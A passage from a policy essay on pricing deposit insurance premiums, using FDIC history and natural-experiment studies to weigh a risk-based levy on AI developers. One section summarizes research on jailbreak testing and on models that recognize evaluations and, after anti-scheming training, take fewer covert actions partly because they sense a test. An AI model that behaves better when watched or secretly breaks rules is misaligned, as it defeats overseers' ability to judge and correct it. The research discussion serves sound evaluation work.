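Another weakness is that the charge depended on the amount of uninsured deposits, not their share of the total. A bank with $180 billion of deposits, 94 percent of them uninsured, would pay on about $164 billion. A bank with $2 trillion of deposits, half of them uninsured, would pay on $995 billion, six times as much, although it would probably be less vulnerable to a run.

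The choice of base had large effects on who paid. According to *Latest FDIC special assessment tougher than 2009 version*, a Risk.net analysis, all but five of the assessed banks paid more than they would have under the FDIC's 2009 method, which based the special assessment on assets minus tier 1 capital.

### What could grade AI developers

A regulator could ask experts to rank AI developers by risk, as the FDIC did with large banks. But there are no catastrophes to check the ranking against, so it would have to rely on indirect evidence.

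The closest thing to a published grade is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI. For its December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on eight companies, mostly from public documents and a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts graded each company in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very powerful systems. Anthropic and OpenAI received an overall C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five a D or D−.

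Raters only partly agree on how developers rank. In July 2025 the institute ranked five American developers in the order Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta. That month another nonprofit, SaferAI, scored Anthropic 35 percent for risk management, OpenAI 33, Meta 22, Google DeepMind 20 and xAI 18. The two raters put eight of the ten pairs of companies in the same order. They differed only on Meta, which SaferAI placed above Google DeepMind and xAI and the institute placed below both. If a levy had charged those three companies different rates, the rates would have depended on which rater the government chose.

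Agreement among the raters would not prove that their grades predict harm, because the raters rely on many of the same documents. Some indicators also reward disclosure, so a developer could raise its grade by publishing a safety policy that it already followed, or one that it would abandon under commercial pressure.

### Tests that models can recognize

It is harder for developers to pass direct tests of their AI models by producing paperwork, and some of these tests show large differences between models. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, tried a common jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards) on models from several developers. One model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

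The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a jailbreak that works across a whole category of harmful requests. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. Finding such a jailbreak for biological misuse took about 10 minutes with the first model and more than seven hours with the second.

Tests like these could justify charging developers different rates, but they couldn't justify a difference of any particular size, because nobody knows how much a seven-hour delay reduces the chance of a catastrophe. The tests also cover known kinds of misuse, much as the FDIC's scorecard covered the kinds of losses banks had suffered in 2008.

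Other safety tests partly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Khoja et al., 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. A developer could improve such a score by training a larger model, which might increase the risk the levy was meant to price.

Models can also often distinguish tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) showed models a mix of tests and records of real use. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated a random test as more likely to be a test than a random real case 83 percent of the time. That equals an accuracy ratio of 0.66, almost as high as the ratio the FDIC's new formula achieved for banks in 2006.

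Tests can understate a model's risk if it behaves better when it thinks it is being tested. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues (2025) trained two OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information. In one of the models, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the training also made the models more likely to recognize tests, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use. A levy based on such tests could charge a developer less because its model had become better at recognizing them, even if the developer had not intended this.

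### Incidents, computing power and audits

A regulator without catastrophes to study could look at smaller incidents instead. The FDIC did something similar in 2006. Few banks had failed recently, so it designed its formula to predict downgrades in examiners' ratings. That formula scored 0.35 just before the crisis. Smaller AI incidents could be an even poorer guide, since a chatbot's everyday errors may have little to do with the chance that someone uses an AI system to create a pandemic.

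Public records such as the AI Incident Database depend heavily on press reports, so they will tend to include more incidents for a popular product than for an equally dangerous obscure one. Developers' own reports would contain more detail, and California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents. But if each report raised a developer's charge, the developer would have a reason to investigate less or to keep quiet. A regulator could reduce this problem by charging for concealed incidents and not for those that developers reported promptly.

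Computing power is much easier to measure, and two raters with the same records should get nearly the same answer. But it goes out of date quickly as a measure of risk. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a developer could match a model's performance two years later with an eighth of the computing power. A levy based on computing power would then charge less for an equally capable model.

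Audits could reveal what precautions a developer takes, which cannot be inferred from its computing power. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The deadline implements a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work without a common standard.

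An auditor with access to a developer's records and staff could learn far more than someone compiling a public index. But a levy would need grades that are comparable across companies, and an auditor that a developer chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The government could assign the auditors and have two of them grade the same developer independently to check whether their grades agree.

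Bank examinations show that access to a firm is not enough to identify its risks in advance. Signature kept its satisfactory rating despite dozens of unresolved problems. Kupiec says SVB's examiners concentrated on governance and the bank's internal models, and did not tell it to fix its unstable funding or its exposure to interest rates. An AI audit that checked only whether a developer had the right committees and procedures could make the same mistake.

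### Whether crude prices are worth having

Insurance law scholar Daniel Schwarcz and cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff doubt that insurance can make AI developers safer. They argue, based on the record of cyber insurance, that insurers struggle to price an individual firm's risk.

Romanosky, Ablon, Kuehn and Jones (2019) found some support for this in *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a study of insurers' filings with American state regulators. Some insurers charged small businesses a flat rate. Others set a base price from a firm's revenue or assets, and some of these then adjusted it for the firm's security practices.

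Cyber insurers have since had more success identifying which precautions matter. In 2023 the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared its clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Clients that had hardened their systems, for instance by disabling unnecessary functions, were nearly six times less likely to suffer an incident. But this kind of analysis requires many policyholders and a steady supply of claims, which are not available for catastrophic AI risk.

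Trout, who proposed that the government insure AI developers, replies to Schwarcz and Wolff that even with crude prices, a developer that might never pay for a disaster has to pay something now, which makes risky projects less profitable. This is a good argument for a charge, but it applies just as well to a charge on computing power, which would not reward developers for being careful.

An imprecise grade can reward precautions if the difference in charges is large enough. Suppose developers graded as risky pay a levy D dollars a year higher than those graded as safe, and each grade is correct with probability q. A developer that takes precautions pays the higher charge with probability 1 − q, and one that skips them pays it with probability q. Taking precautions therefore saves (2q − 1) × D dollars a year on average.

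In 2006, the FDIC's old method ordered pairs of banks correctly 67 percent of the time. If developers' grades are correct at that rate and the precautions cost $200 million a year, the difference in charges, D, has to exceed about $590 million. If the grades are correct 85 percent of the time, about $290 million is enough. If they are random, no difference would work. The government could make up for less accurate grades by increasing D, but with 67 percent accuracy it would wrongly charge a third of careful developers the higher rate.

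The calculation assumes the errors are random. If a developer could get a good grade by spending $20 million on better paperwork or on training its models to pass the tests, it would do that rather than spend $200 million on precautions, and a wider spread would only make the cheaper option more profitable.

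## Natural experiments: what banks did when their premiums changed

A bank whose premium rises can become safer, pay the higher premium, or look for a cheaper way to lower it. Comparing banks with high and low premiums cannot show how banks respond, because under a risk-based schedule the banks that pay more were riskier to begin with. Natural experiments provide better evidence, because an event changes the premiums of some banks but not of similar ones, for reasons that have little to do with their risk.

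### Two funds with different prices

Shoukry, an economist at the FDIC, identified a natural experiment from the mid-1990s. Since 1989 the FDIC had run one insurance fund for banks and another for thrifts. From 1993 both funds charged the same rates, with each keeping those rates until it reached its target reserve ratio. The bank fund reached its target in May 1995, but the thrift fund was still far short, partly because nearly half of its premiums went toward costs left over from the thrift failures of the 1980s.

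From July 1995 a sound bank therefore paid 4 basis points, and from January 1996 it paid nothing, while an equally sound thrift still paid 23. On $900 million of deposits, the difference at 1996 rates was $2.07 million a year. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that a gap of about this size would cost members of the thrift fund $1.4 billion a year, or roughly 18 percent of their 1994 pretax income. Congress closed the gap by charging those members a one-time 65.7 basis points in the third quarter of 1996 to fill the fund. Shoukry counts six quarters of unequal premiums, through the end of 1996, although the lower schedule for thrifts formally dates from October.

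The timing of the premium change was close to accidental for any single institution. In 1992 the FDIC had adopted a plan to rebuild the bank fund over as long as 15 years, but banks became so profitable in 1993 that rebuilding it took only three. No bank or thrift could have brought the date forward by becoming safer, and a ban on switching funds, in force since 1989, kept most of them in the fund they already belonged to. But the change was not a complete surprise, and some institutions reacted shortly before it happened.

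Banks and thrifts differed on average. Home loans made up 50 percent of the assets of thrift fund members and 17 percent of the assets of bank fund members. But the legal differences between banks and thrifts had largely faded, and some banks looked much like thrifts. Shoukry used each institution's characteristics before the gap to estimate how likely it was to belong to the thrift fund. He then dropped institutions with a likelihood below 10 percent or above 90 percent, because they had no good match in the other fund. This left 565 members of the thrift fund, with 46.5 percent of their assets in home loans, and 539 members of the bank fund, with 39.5 percent.

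He compared how the two groups changed over time, so any fixed difference between them cancels out. He also adjusted for size, age, types of assets, capital and CAMELS rating.

### What the higher premiums cost

Over the first four quarters, return on assets at thrift fund members fell by about 16.5 basis points relative to bank fund members. The drop was about 20 percent of what thrift fund members had been earning just before the gap opened. For an institution with $1 billion of assets, it amounts to $1.65 million a year.

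The estimate already includes the effect of anything the institutions did to protect their profits. The premium gap averaged 21 basis points of deposits over those four quarters, or roughly 18 basis points of assets before tax. The loss of profit was nearly as large, so the institutions recovered little of the extra cost.

A thrift could not get the bank fund's rates by becoming safer, so this part of the study shows that a premium can hurt an institution, but not that it changes how much risk the institution takes. Shoukry therefore also estimated how much institutions gained from taking risk. Among those that paid the lowest rate between 1993 and mid-1995, institutions with less capital were not more profitable, and neither were those with a CAMELS rating of 2 instead of 1. If anything, returns were about 9 basis points higher for each extra percentage point of capital relative to assets.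 He concludes that the condition for choosing safety held, and that fairly small differences in premiums may be enough to discourage excessive risk.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. If risk earned these institutions nothing extra, they had little reason to take it even under a flat rate, so the premium had little risk-taking to deter. The data also come from an economic expansion, and from institutions that were in the best category and stayed in business until the end of 1997, which leaves out most of the banks that took large risks and lost. Shoukry notes that the averages may hide some banks that profited from excessive risk.

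### Whether steeper rates made institutions safer

The bank fund's new schedule charged less overall than the thrift fund's, but it was also steeper, meaning that premiums rose more with risk. A well-capitalized institution with a CAMELS rating of 4 or 5 could save 17 basis points in the bank fund by reaching the best category, but only 6 in the thrift fund.

Shoukry used this difference to test whether premiums affect risk. For each pair of consecutive quarters from 1993 to 1997, he checked whether each institution outside the best category had moved to a cheaper one. During the gap and just before it, members of the bank fund were more likely to have done so than members of the thrift fund. He also checked whether institutions in the best category had dropped out of it, and found that members of the bank fund were less likely to. In most quarters when the two funds had the same schedule,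 membership made no clear difference to either result.

This is the most direct evidence that risk-based premiums make banks safer, and the pattern over time is hard to dismiss. But the steeper schedule did not raise the reward for most institutions that had room to improve. The table shows Shoukry's figures for the end of 1995 and how many basis points each institution could save by reaching the best category.

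| Category | Share of bank fund | Share of thrift fund | Saving, bank fund | Saving, thrift fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalized, CAMELS 3 | 4.2% | 5.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Adequately capitalized, CAMELS 1 or 2 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3 | 3 |
| Adequately capitalized, CAMELS 3 | 0.2% | 0.8% | 10 | 6 |
| Well capitalized, CAMELS 4 or 5 | 0.9% | 0.8% | 17 | 6 |
| Adequately capitalized, CAMELS 4 or 5 | 0.3% | 1.1% | 24 | 7 |
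| Less than adequately capitalized, CAMELS 4 or 5 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 27 | 8 |

About three-quarters of the bank fund's members outside the best category, and 70 percent of the thrift fund's, were in the top two rows, where improving saved 3 basis points in either fund. A well-capitalized bank rated 3 did have more to lose from a further downgrade in the bank fund, where it would cost 14 basis points, compared with 3 in the thrift fund. That may have made the bank more careful, but it is a weaker incentive than a larger reward for improving.

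The lower level of the bank fund's premiums could also explain part of the result. The fund's members kept more profit, which adds to capital and can improve an examiner's view of a bank's earnings. The one-time charge in 1996 had the opposite effect on thrifts. Lower premiums cannot be the whole explanation, because some of the improvement came before they had added anything to profits. However, the test covered nearly all banks and thrifts rather than only the matched institutions, so it relies more heavily on statistical adjustments to make them comparable.

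Shoukry also did not measure whether the institutions that moved to a better category went on to fail less often. An institution could reach the best category by raising enough capital to cross a threshold or by fixing the problems its examiners had listed. Either would usually make it safer, but an institution that moves up because of a premium may not become as safe as those that were already there.

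### Ways around the charge

Thrift fund members also found ways to pay less without becoming safer. Premiums then applied only to domestic deposits, so institutions facing the higher rate replaced some of their deposits with premium-free loans from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders. Shoukry estimates that deposits fell by about 1.2 percent of their liabilities relative to the bank fund's members.

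The saving was small. An institution with $900 million of liabilities would have moved $10.8 million, which at 23 basis points cuts a premium of about $2 million by about $25,000 a year. The switch did not reduce the FDIC's risk, because these loans are secured and so are repaid before the FDIC. Banks also wanted to keep the option of borrowing this way without paying a premium. When the FDIC consulted on the assessment base in the 1990s, it received 731 comments, according to its working paper *Should Bank Liability Structure Influence Deposit Insurance Pricing?* (2002). More than 60 percent appeared to be form letters objecting to a premium on Federal Home Loan Bank loans.

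Members of the thrift fund also took more risk, mainly by holding fewer liquid assets. They held less cash, and their lending grew about 1.5 percentage points a year faster than that of the bank fund's members, while their securities holdings grew about 9 points slower. Loans usually pay more than cash or securities but are harder to sell quickly. The extra lending raised their interest income at about the time their premiums became a disadvantage. Shoukry found no strong evidence that they moved into riskier types of loans or that more of their loans went bad.

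Some institutions moved deposits into the cheaper fund despite the rules against it. A few banks held deposits insured by both funds. When such a bank sold deposits to another, one formula set the drop in the seller's thrift fund deposits and a different formula set the rise in the buyer's. In mid-1995, Home Savings of America sold more than $8 billion of deposits to Greenpoint Financial. Its thrift fund deposits fell by about $7 billion that year, but Greenpoint's rose by only about $3 billion. The remaining $4 billion had in effect changed funds, which at 23 basis points saved the two companies about $9 million a year.

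Other thrifts acted more openly. TCF, a thrift company with $7.5 billion of assets, applied for a bank charter to open bank branches inside its thrift offices and offer its own depositors higher interest rates to switch. Its chairman complained that Bank of America paid premiums of only $2,000 a year on around $200 billion of deposits, while TCF, with $5 billion, owed between $10 million and $12 million.

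Deposits could move only because two insurers charged different premiums, and the United States has had a single fund for banks and thrifts since 2006. Shoukry argues that his results may understate how well premiums work today, because the 2011 change in the assessment base also removed the advantage of borrowing from the Federal Home Loan Banks.

### What the wider base did in 2011

That change, from domestic deposits to roughly all liabilities, was another kind of natural experiment, because it changed which funding banks paid premiums on and was not a response to any one bank's risk. *The 2011 FDIC assessment on banks' managed liabilities* (Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire, 2013) treats it as a corrective tax on wholesale funding, the short-term money that banks borrow from other financial institutions, which tend to withdraw it in a panic. A large bank might previously have paid 10 basis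 points on deposits and nothing on wholesale funding. Under the new system it might pay 8 on both, so wholesale funding would lose its 10-point advantage.

Banks quickly shifted their funding toward deposits, which rose from 66.7 percent of assets at US-chartered banks in September 2010 to 72.6 percent at the end of 2011. The largest banks, which had relied most on wholesale funding, shifted the most. Overnight interest rates fell by 5 to 10 basis points, which suggests that banks passed much of the new charge on to the institutions that lent to them.

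But most US branches of foreign banks do not have FDIC insurance, so they did not pay the charge. The Federal Reserve was buying $600 billion of government bonds at the time and paying for them with reserves, which are balances that banks hold at the Fed. Foreign branches took about two-thirds of the increase in reserves between September 2010 and mid-2012, although they had only about $1.5 trillion of assets and US-chartered banks had more than $10 trillion. They funded these reserves with the kind of wholesale borrowing that the charge discouraged American banks from using. Kreicher and colleagues call the effect on global financial stability ambiguous at best.

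The bond purchases complicate the evidence because they put new deposits into American banks regardless of what the FDIC charged. Congress had also temporarily extended unlimited insurance to some deposits. The evidence on foreign branches is better. In an earlier round of bond buying, before the base changed, these branches took only a quarter to a third of the new reserves. Kreicher and colleagues also compared insured and uninsured offices of the same foreign banks and found that the uninsured offices accounted for most of the growth. Comparing offices of the same bank rules out many differences between parent companies as the explanation.

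The episode shows that banks change how they fund themselves when a charge makes one source more expensive than another. It provides little evidence on whether charging riskier banks a higher rate makes them safer, because the new base applied to safe and risky banks alike. It also shows that a charge can push an activity toward firms outside its reach. A levy that only one country imposed on AI developers might have the same effect.

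### Higher premiums and the search for yield

Another study used a bend in the FDIC's rate schedule. From 2011 to 2016, a formula set each small Category I bank's initial rate based on its measured risk, with a minimum of 5 basis points before any adjustments. A slight increase in measured risk therefore raised the premium for a bank whose formula rate was 6, but not for one whose formula rate was 3 or 4. Banks with formula rates just below and just above 5 should otherwise be very similar, so if the trend in their behavior also changes at that point, the premium is the likely cause.

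*Deposit Insurance Premiums and Bank Risk* (Kim and Rezende, 2023) used this method and found that higher premiums lead banks to "search for yield", or move into riskier assets to earn more income. Banks held fewer reserves, which carry no credit risk, and lent more to other banks. An earlier draft, *Deposit Insurance Premiums and Arbitrage* (Kim and Rezende, 2019), estimated that one extra basis point of premium cut the average bank's excess reserves from $6 million to $1 million and raised its lending to other banks from $4 million to $17 million.

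These sums are modest for banks with $100 million to $5 billion of assets, and overnight loans to other banks carry little risk. The estimates also apply only to safe banks near the minimum rate. But the cause applies more widely, because the FDIC charges a bank the same rate whether it keeps a dollar at the Fed or lends it out. The premium therefore takes a larger share of the income from the safest assets.

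Kim and Rezende also checked for unusual clustering of banks around the floor and found none, and their results held up. We would expect clustering if many banks were reducing their measured risk just enough to get the minimum rate, because going further earned them nothing. Its absence is weak evidence that banks did not fine-tune their risk for a reward of at most 4 basis points, although they may have been unable to control the formula's inputs that closely.

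*Do Deposit Insurance Premiums Affect Bank Risk-Taking?* (Karels and Weber, 2004) was less encouraging, finding that higher premiums went with more risk at American banks from 1972 to 1995. It sorted the banks into groups for each year and measured risk by how widely profits varied within a group. The study was not a natural experiment. Premiums rose by almost 600 percent between 1980 and 1994 largely because banks were failing, so risk may have raised premiums instead of the other way around. Every bank paid the same rate in all but the last three years, so the study mostly concerns the level of premiums rather than differences between banks.

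It is still consistent with the two better-designed studies, which both found that banks sought more income when their premiums went up. A high overall level of premiums takes money from every bank without rewarding any of them for being careful. Only premiums that rise steeply with risk reward care, and the evidence that they work comes almost entirely from Shoukry's comparison of the two funds.

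### Stock prices and comparisons between countries

Investors seem to have expected the first risk-based schedule to matter, even though it was narrow. Cornett, Mehran and Tehranian (1998), in *The impact of risk-based premiums on FDIC-insured institutions*, studied how bank share prices moved in 1991 and 1992 on news that made such premiums more or less likely. News that made them more likely raised the share prices of healthy, well-capitalized banks and lowered those of risky ones.

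The share price reactions show who investors expected to gain and lose, so they are evidence that risk-based premiums would reduce cross-subsidy. They don't show whether premiums would reduce moral hazard, because a risky bank's shares would fall whether it planned to become safer or just to pay more. Investors were also reacting to a law with many other parts. *The impact of FDICIA on bank returns and risk*, by Akhigbe and Whyte, found that the 1991 Act as a whole significantly reduced bank risk, but this finding doesn't separate the effect of the premiums from the effect of the Act's stricter rules on weak banks.

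According to Shoukry's review, *How Country and Safety-Net Characteristics Affect Bank Risk-Shifting* (Hovakimian, Kane and Laeven, 2002) is among the studies that compared countries and found that deposit insurance causes less moral hazard where premiums depend on risk. But countries that adopt such premiums may also have better supervisors and stronger courts, either of which could restrain banks. Large samples do not solve this problem. *How Does Deposit Insurance Affect Bank Risk?* (Anginer, Demirgüç-Kunt and Zhu, 2013) covered 4,109 banks in 96 countries and found that generous safety nets made banks riskier in the years before the 2008 crisis. This supports acting against moral hazard, but it does not show that premiums are the right tool.

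Shoukry suggests looking for a country that switches from flat-rate to risk-based premiums without changing much else. India may become such a case. It replaced its flat rate with risk-based premiums on April 1, 2026, according to the Centre for Financial Accountability, so there has been little time for results.

### Two readings of the crowded best category

At the end of 1995, 93.5 percent of the bank fund's members and 90.5 percent of the thrift fund's were in the best category. The usual explanation is that the categories were too crude to tell banks apart. Shoukry suggests instead that banks had made themselves safe enough to qualify because the premiums gave them a reason to. If he is right, the crowding in the best category is a sign that the premiums worked, and a regulator that saw nearly every firm earn the top grade should not assume that its grades were useless.

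The timing counts against this as a general explanation. Garnett and colleagues report that the FDIC expected most banks to qualify for the best category before it finalized the system. The best category was also nearly as crowded in the thrift fund as in the bank fund, even though the thrift fund's premiums differed less between categories. Whatever the reason so many banks qualified, they were not equally safe, as later failure rates within Category I showed.

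Banks also had reasons other than the premium to meet the FDIC's capital thresholds. The FDIC took these thresholds from the 1991 Act's rules on weak banks, so a bank that fell below them faced possible restrictions on its business as well as a higher premium. For a well-run bank, avoiding regulators' attention was probably worth more than the 3 basis points that dropping to the next capital group would add to its premium.

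Those rules applied equally to both funds, so they cannot easily explain why members of the bank fund improved more often in 1995 and 1996. Shoukry's evidence therefore supports the favorable reading for a few institutions near the edge of the best category. The great majority would have qualified for that category anyway, and their crowding into it mainly reflects categories that were too broad.

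## Studies of the economic cycle: charges that rise in bad times

Risk-based premiums tend to be highest in a recession, when banks can least afford them. Economists call such charges procyclical because they strengthen booms and deepen downturns. If banks respond to higher premiums by lending less, businesses that depend on bank loans cut back too, and the recession gets worse.

### Two reasons premiums rise in a recession

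When more of a bank's borrowers default, its own rate rises because its condition has worsened and it is more likely to fail. The insurer may also raise every bank's rate because failures have drained its fund. Suppose a recession moves a bank with $900 million of deposits from a rate of 5 basis points to 15, and the insurer then adds 7 basis points for every bank. The bank's annual premium rises from $450,000 to $1.98 million. Its own condition accounts for $900,000 of the increase, and the depleted fund for $630,000.

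Only the $900,000 reflects what the bank is likely to cost the fund, since the $630,000 pays for other banks that have already failed. Pennacchi concludes that an insurer cannot set premiums that both keep its fund steady and price each bank's risk fairly, because the size of the fund depends on past losses. Charging purely by risk would remove the increase that pays for past failures but keep the increase that reflects the bank's own risk.

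### The emergency charges of 2009

The fund's balance fell from $52.8 billion to $45.2 billion in the second quarter of 2008, mostly because the FDIC set money aside for failures it expected soon. *Crisis and Response*, the FDIC's history of the years 2008 to 2013, reports that the reserve ratio had dropped below 1.15 percent, so the law required a plan to restore it. In October 2008 the FDIC proposed raising every bank's rate by 7 basis points, and the increase took effect on January 1, 2009. The safest banks, which had paid 5 to 7 basis points, now paid 12 to 14.

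The increase gave no bank a new reason to be careful, because the difference in dollars between the highest and lowest rates stayed the same. The riskiest banks had paid 43 basis points, more than eight times the lowest rate. They now paid 50, about four times the lowest rate.

As failures accelerated, the FDIC added a one-time special assessment. It first planned to charge 20 basis points of deposits, but reduced this after banks objected and other emergency fees brought in money. The final charge was 5 basis points of a bank's assets minus its tier 1 capital, and it raised $5.5 billion. A safe bank with $1 billion of assets, $900 million of deposits and $100 million of capital would have paid $450,000. With the higher regular rate, its total for 2009 would have been about $1.5 million, compared with $450,000 at the lowest rate the year before.

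The fund's balance still fell below zero in the third quarter. In the fourth, the FDIC made banks pay about three years of premiums in advance, which brought in $45.7 billion. This gave the agency cash to protect depositors without immediately reducing bank profits, because banks could record the payment as an asset and deduct it from earnings gradually. For the same reason, the prepayment did not raise the fund's balance, which ended the year at minus $20.9 billion.

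The FDIC could have borrowed from the Treasury instead of imposing the special assessment. It chose not to because a loan would have supplied cash without raising the fund's balance, and it feared that a balance near zero would confuse the public about whether deposits were safe. The balance then fell below zero and stayed there for seven quarters, but insured depositors lost nothing. The FDIC also extended its plan for rebuilding the fund from five years to seven in February 2009, and to eight that September after Congress changed the law. An insurer with government backing can therefore spread the cost of a crisis over many years.

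### What the law of the 1990s would have charged

The rules behind the zero premiums of 1996 to 2006 could have produced much larger swings, because they required higher premiums once the reserve ratio fell below 1.25 percent. Konstas (2005), in *A Moving-Average Formula for Calculating Deposit Insurance Assessments*, worked out what banks would have paid if the FDIC had kept the ratio at 1.25 percent every year from 1940 to 1995. Konstas, an economist at the agency, calculated each year's premiums as

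premiums = costs + 1.25% × growth in insured deposits − interest earned by the fund

In 1991 the fund's costs were $16.9 billion. Growth in deposits added about $0.35 billion to the amount it needed, and interest would have covered about $2 billion. Banks would have had to pay the remaining $15.2 billion, or 62.8 basis points of their deposits, in 1991 and nothing in 1992.

The table compares these rates with the average rates banks actually paid and with two alternatives Konstas tested. The alternatives spread the fund's costs by charging banks for the average cost over the previous four or six years. All rates are in basis points of deposits.

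| Year | Actual average | 1.25% rule | Four-year average | Six-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 8.3 | 32.3 | 18.3 | 16.6 |
| 1989 | 8.3 | 17.7 | 28.4 | 24.4 |
| 1990 | 12.0 | 49.0 | 39.9 | 31.9 |
| 1991 | 21.3 | 62.8 | 30.3 | 29.3 |
| 1992 | 23.0 | 0 | 19.7 | 24.9 |
| 1993 | 24.4 | 0 | 2.1 | 15.9 |

Under the 1.25 percent rule, premiums would have taken about 75 percent of the industry's profits in 1990 and 85 percent in 1991. Much of the 1991 premium would have covered failures that never happened, because the FDIC had expected many more banks to fail than did. Between 1992 and 1994, it moved $11.2 billion from its loss reserves back into the fund. If banks must cover expected losses immediately, they pay more whenever the insurer overestimates those losses.

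The simulation probably overstates what the FDIC would have charged. Under the law, the FDIC could either refill the fund within a year or charge at least 23 basis points under a plan lasting up to 15 years. Konstas modeled the stricter option, the one-year refill. Since that would have taken 85 percent of bank profits, the agency would surely have chosen the longer plan.

Averaging over six years would have cut the highest rate by half, to 31.9 basis points. But the fund would have shrunk to 0.14 percent of insured deposits in 1991, and banks would still have paid their highest rates in the worst years. Starting with a bigger fund would have helped more than averaging over more years.

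### What volatile premiums cost banks

Even if premiums average out over time, shareholders may dislike the swings. Shaffer (1997), in *Deposit Insurance Pricing*, estimated that passing each year's losses straight on to banks would increase the volatility of their return on equity by 46 basis points a year, based on data from 1934 to 1995. Shaffer put the cost to banks at $1.2 billion a year, based on the extra return that investors have historically demanded for holding risky shares. With data from 1980 onward, the estimate was $4.4 billion. The estimates differ widely because they depend on how often one expects a crisis like that of the 1980s.

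Shaffer proposed holding the average premium constant, somewhere between 9 and 15 basis points, and letting the fund rise and fall. If the fund went negative, as it later did, it could borrow from the government and repay the loan from future premiums. To keep the rate in line with losses, the FDIC could base it on average losses over the previous fifty years. Riskier banks could still pay more than safer ones, since only the average has to stay constant.

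Shaffer also suggested paying for the fund with a tax on bank profits, so that banks would pay most in good years. From 1950 to 1993, banks' return on equity had a standard deviation of 304 basis points. A constant premium would have reduced that by 7 basis points, and a profits tax by 15. The reductions are small because premiums were low and changed little in most of those years. The main reason for stable rates is therefore to avoid the spikes in premiums that the 1990s law could have caused.

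### Whether higher premiums reduce lending

Banks usually pay more for deposit insurance when the economy is weak, so a fall in lending at such times does not show that premiums caused it. Hess and Rhee (2022), in *The Procyclicality of FDIC Deposit Insurance Premiums*, tried to isolate the effect of premiums by comparing banks with credit unions. Credit unions are nonprofit lenders that face the same economy as banks but have a separate insurer, which did not raise its charges at the start of 2009.

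Hess and Rhee compared the quarter before each change in premium rates with the quarter after it, leaving out banks whose own risk category had changed. After the 7-basis-point increase of 2009, quarterly loan growth at banks fell by 1.6 percentage points relative to credit unions. After the FDIC cut premium rates in 2011, relative loan growth rose by 0.3 points. They think the response to the cut was smaller because banks had expected the cut.

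Credit unions' loan growth also fell relative to banks' when the credit unions' own insurer charged them. It fell by 1.4 points with a charge of roughly 10 basis points in late 2009, and by 0.5 points with a charge of roughly 2 basis points in late 2010. This makes it harder to argue that the recession simply hit banks harder than credit unions.

The size of the 2009 effect is still surprising. A bank with $900 million of deposits and $640 million of loans would have paid an extra $630,000 a year and, by this estimate, made about $10 million less in loans within one quarter. If the bank keeps capital equal to a tenth of its assets, losing $630,000 of capital would force it to shrink by only $6.3 million, and the loss would take a year to build up. Some of the estimated effect may have other causes. Banks make more business and real estate loans than credit unions, and comparing two neighboring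 quarters can pick up seasonal patterns. Hess and Rhee gave more weight to credit unions that resembled banks and found a similar fall of about 2 points, but this weighting could not remove every difference.

The effect on the whole economy would also be smaller than the 1.6-point estimate implies, because the estimate gives every bank equal weight regardless of size. Banks with less than $100 million of assets cut their loan growth by about 2 points, while those with more than $10 billion, which held most of the industry's assets, showed no significant change. The burden fell on the customers of small banks, who often have nowhere else to borrow.

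Evidence from the 1990s is mixed on whether higher premiums reduce lending. Hess and Rhee found that banks increased their lending relative to thrifts when the bank fund's premiums fell in 1995, but that thrifts did not do the same when their own premiums fell in 1997. Shoukry found that the institutions paying more in those years expanded their lending faster. A premium increase can make a bank lend less because its funding costs more, or lend more because it needs the income. Lending less seems more likely in a crisis, when capital is scarce and good borrowers are hard to find.

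The charges came at a bad time. Zions Bancorporation, a regional banking company based in Utah, paid $6.5 million in premiums in 2007, when it earned $502 million. In 2009 it lost $1.2 billion and paid $100.5 million in premiums.

### Premiums compared with capital rules

Regulators can also protect the fund in a recession by making banks hold more capital, but this may restrict lending more than premiums do. *Risk-Based Capital Standards, Deposit Insurance, and Procyclicality* (Pennacchi, 2004) proved that if a bank cannot sell new shares, its assets shrink less when it pays a fair premium than when it has to restore a fair level of capital.

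Suppose the bank with $1 billion of assets and $900 million of deposits loses $20 million, leaving it with $80 million of capital. To restore capital to a tenth of assets, it has to shrink to $800 million of assets by selling or not renewing $180 million of loans and repaying deposits. If regulators instead let it operate with less capital and charge a fair premium, the premium rises by about $550,000 under Merton's formula when the volatility of the bank's assets is 5 percent. Even if volatility doubled to 10 percent, the total premium would be about $10 million.

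The proof covers only the bank's assets just after it pays the premium. It doesn't account for the possibility that the bank will choose to lend less because deposits cost more, the effect Hess and Rhee measured. A $10 million premium would also take an eighth of the bank's remaining capital, making it more likely to fail during the recession. Pennacchi favors a mixture in which regulators let capital fall somewhat in a recession and charge more for the added risk.

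### Spreading an increase over several years

Pennacchi's other proposal would make premiums change slowly by dividing each bank's insurance into overlapping contracts. With five-year contracts, each covers a fifth of the bank's deposits at a fixed rate. One expires every year, and the insurer replaces it at a rate that reflects the bank's current risk.

In the following simplified example, a two-year recession raises the fair rate for a new contract from 10 basis points to 60.

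| Year | Fair rate for a new contract | Bank's rate with one-year contracts | Bank's rate with five overlapping contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the recession | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 (recession) | 60 | 60 | 20 |
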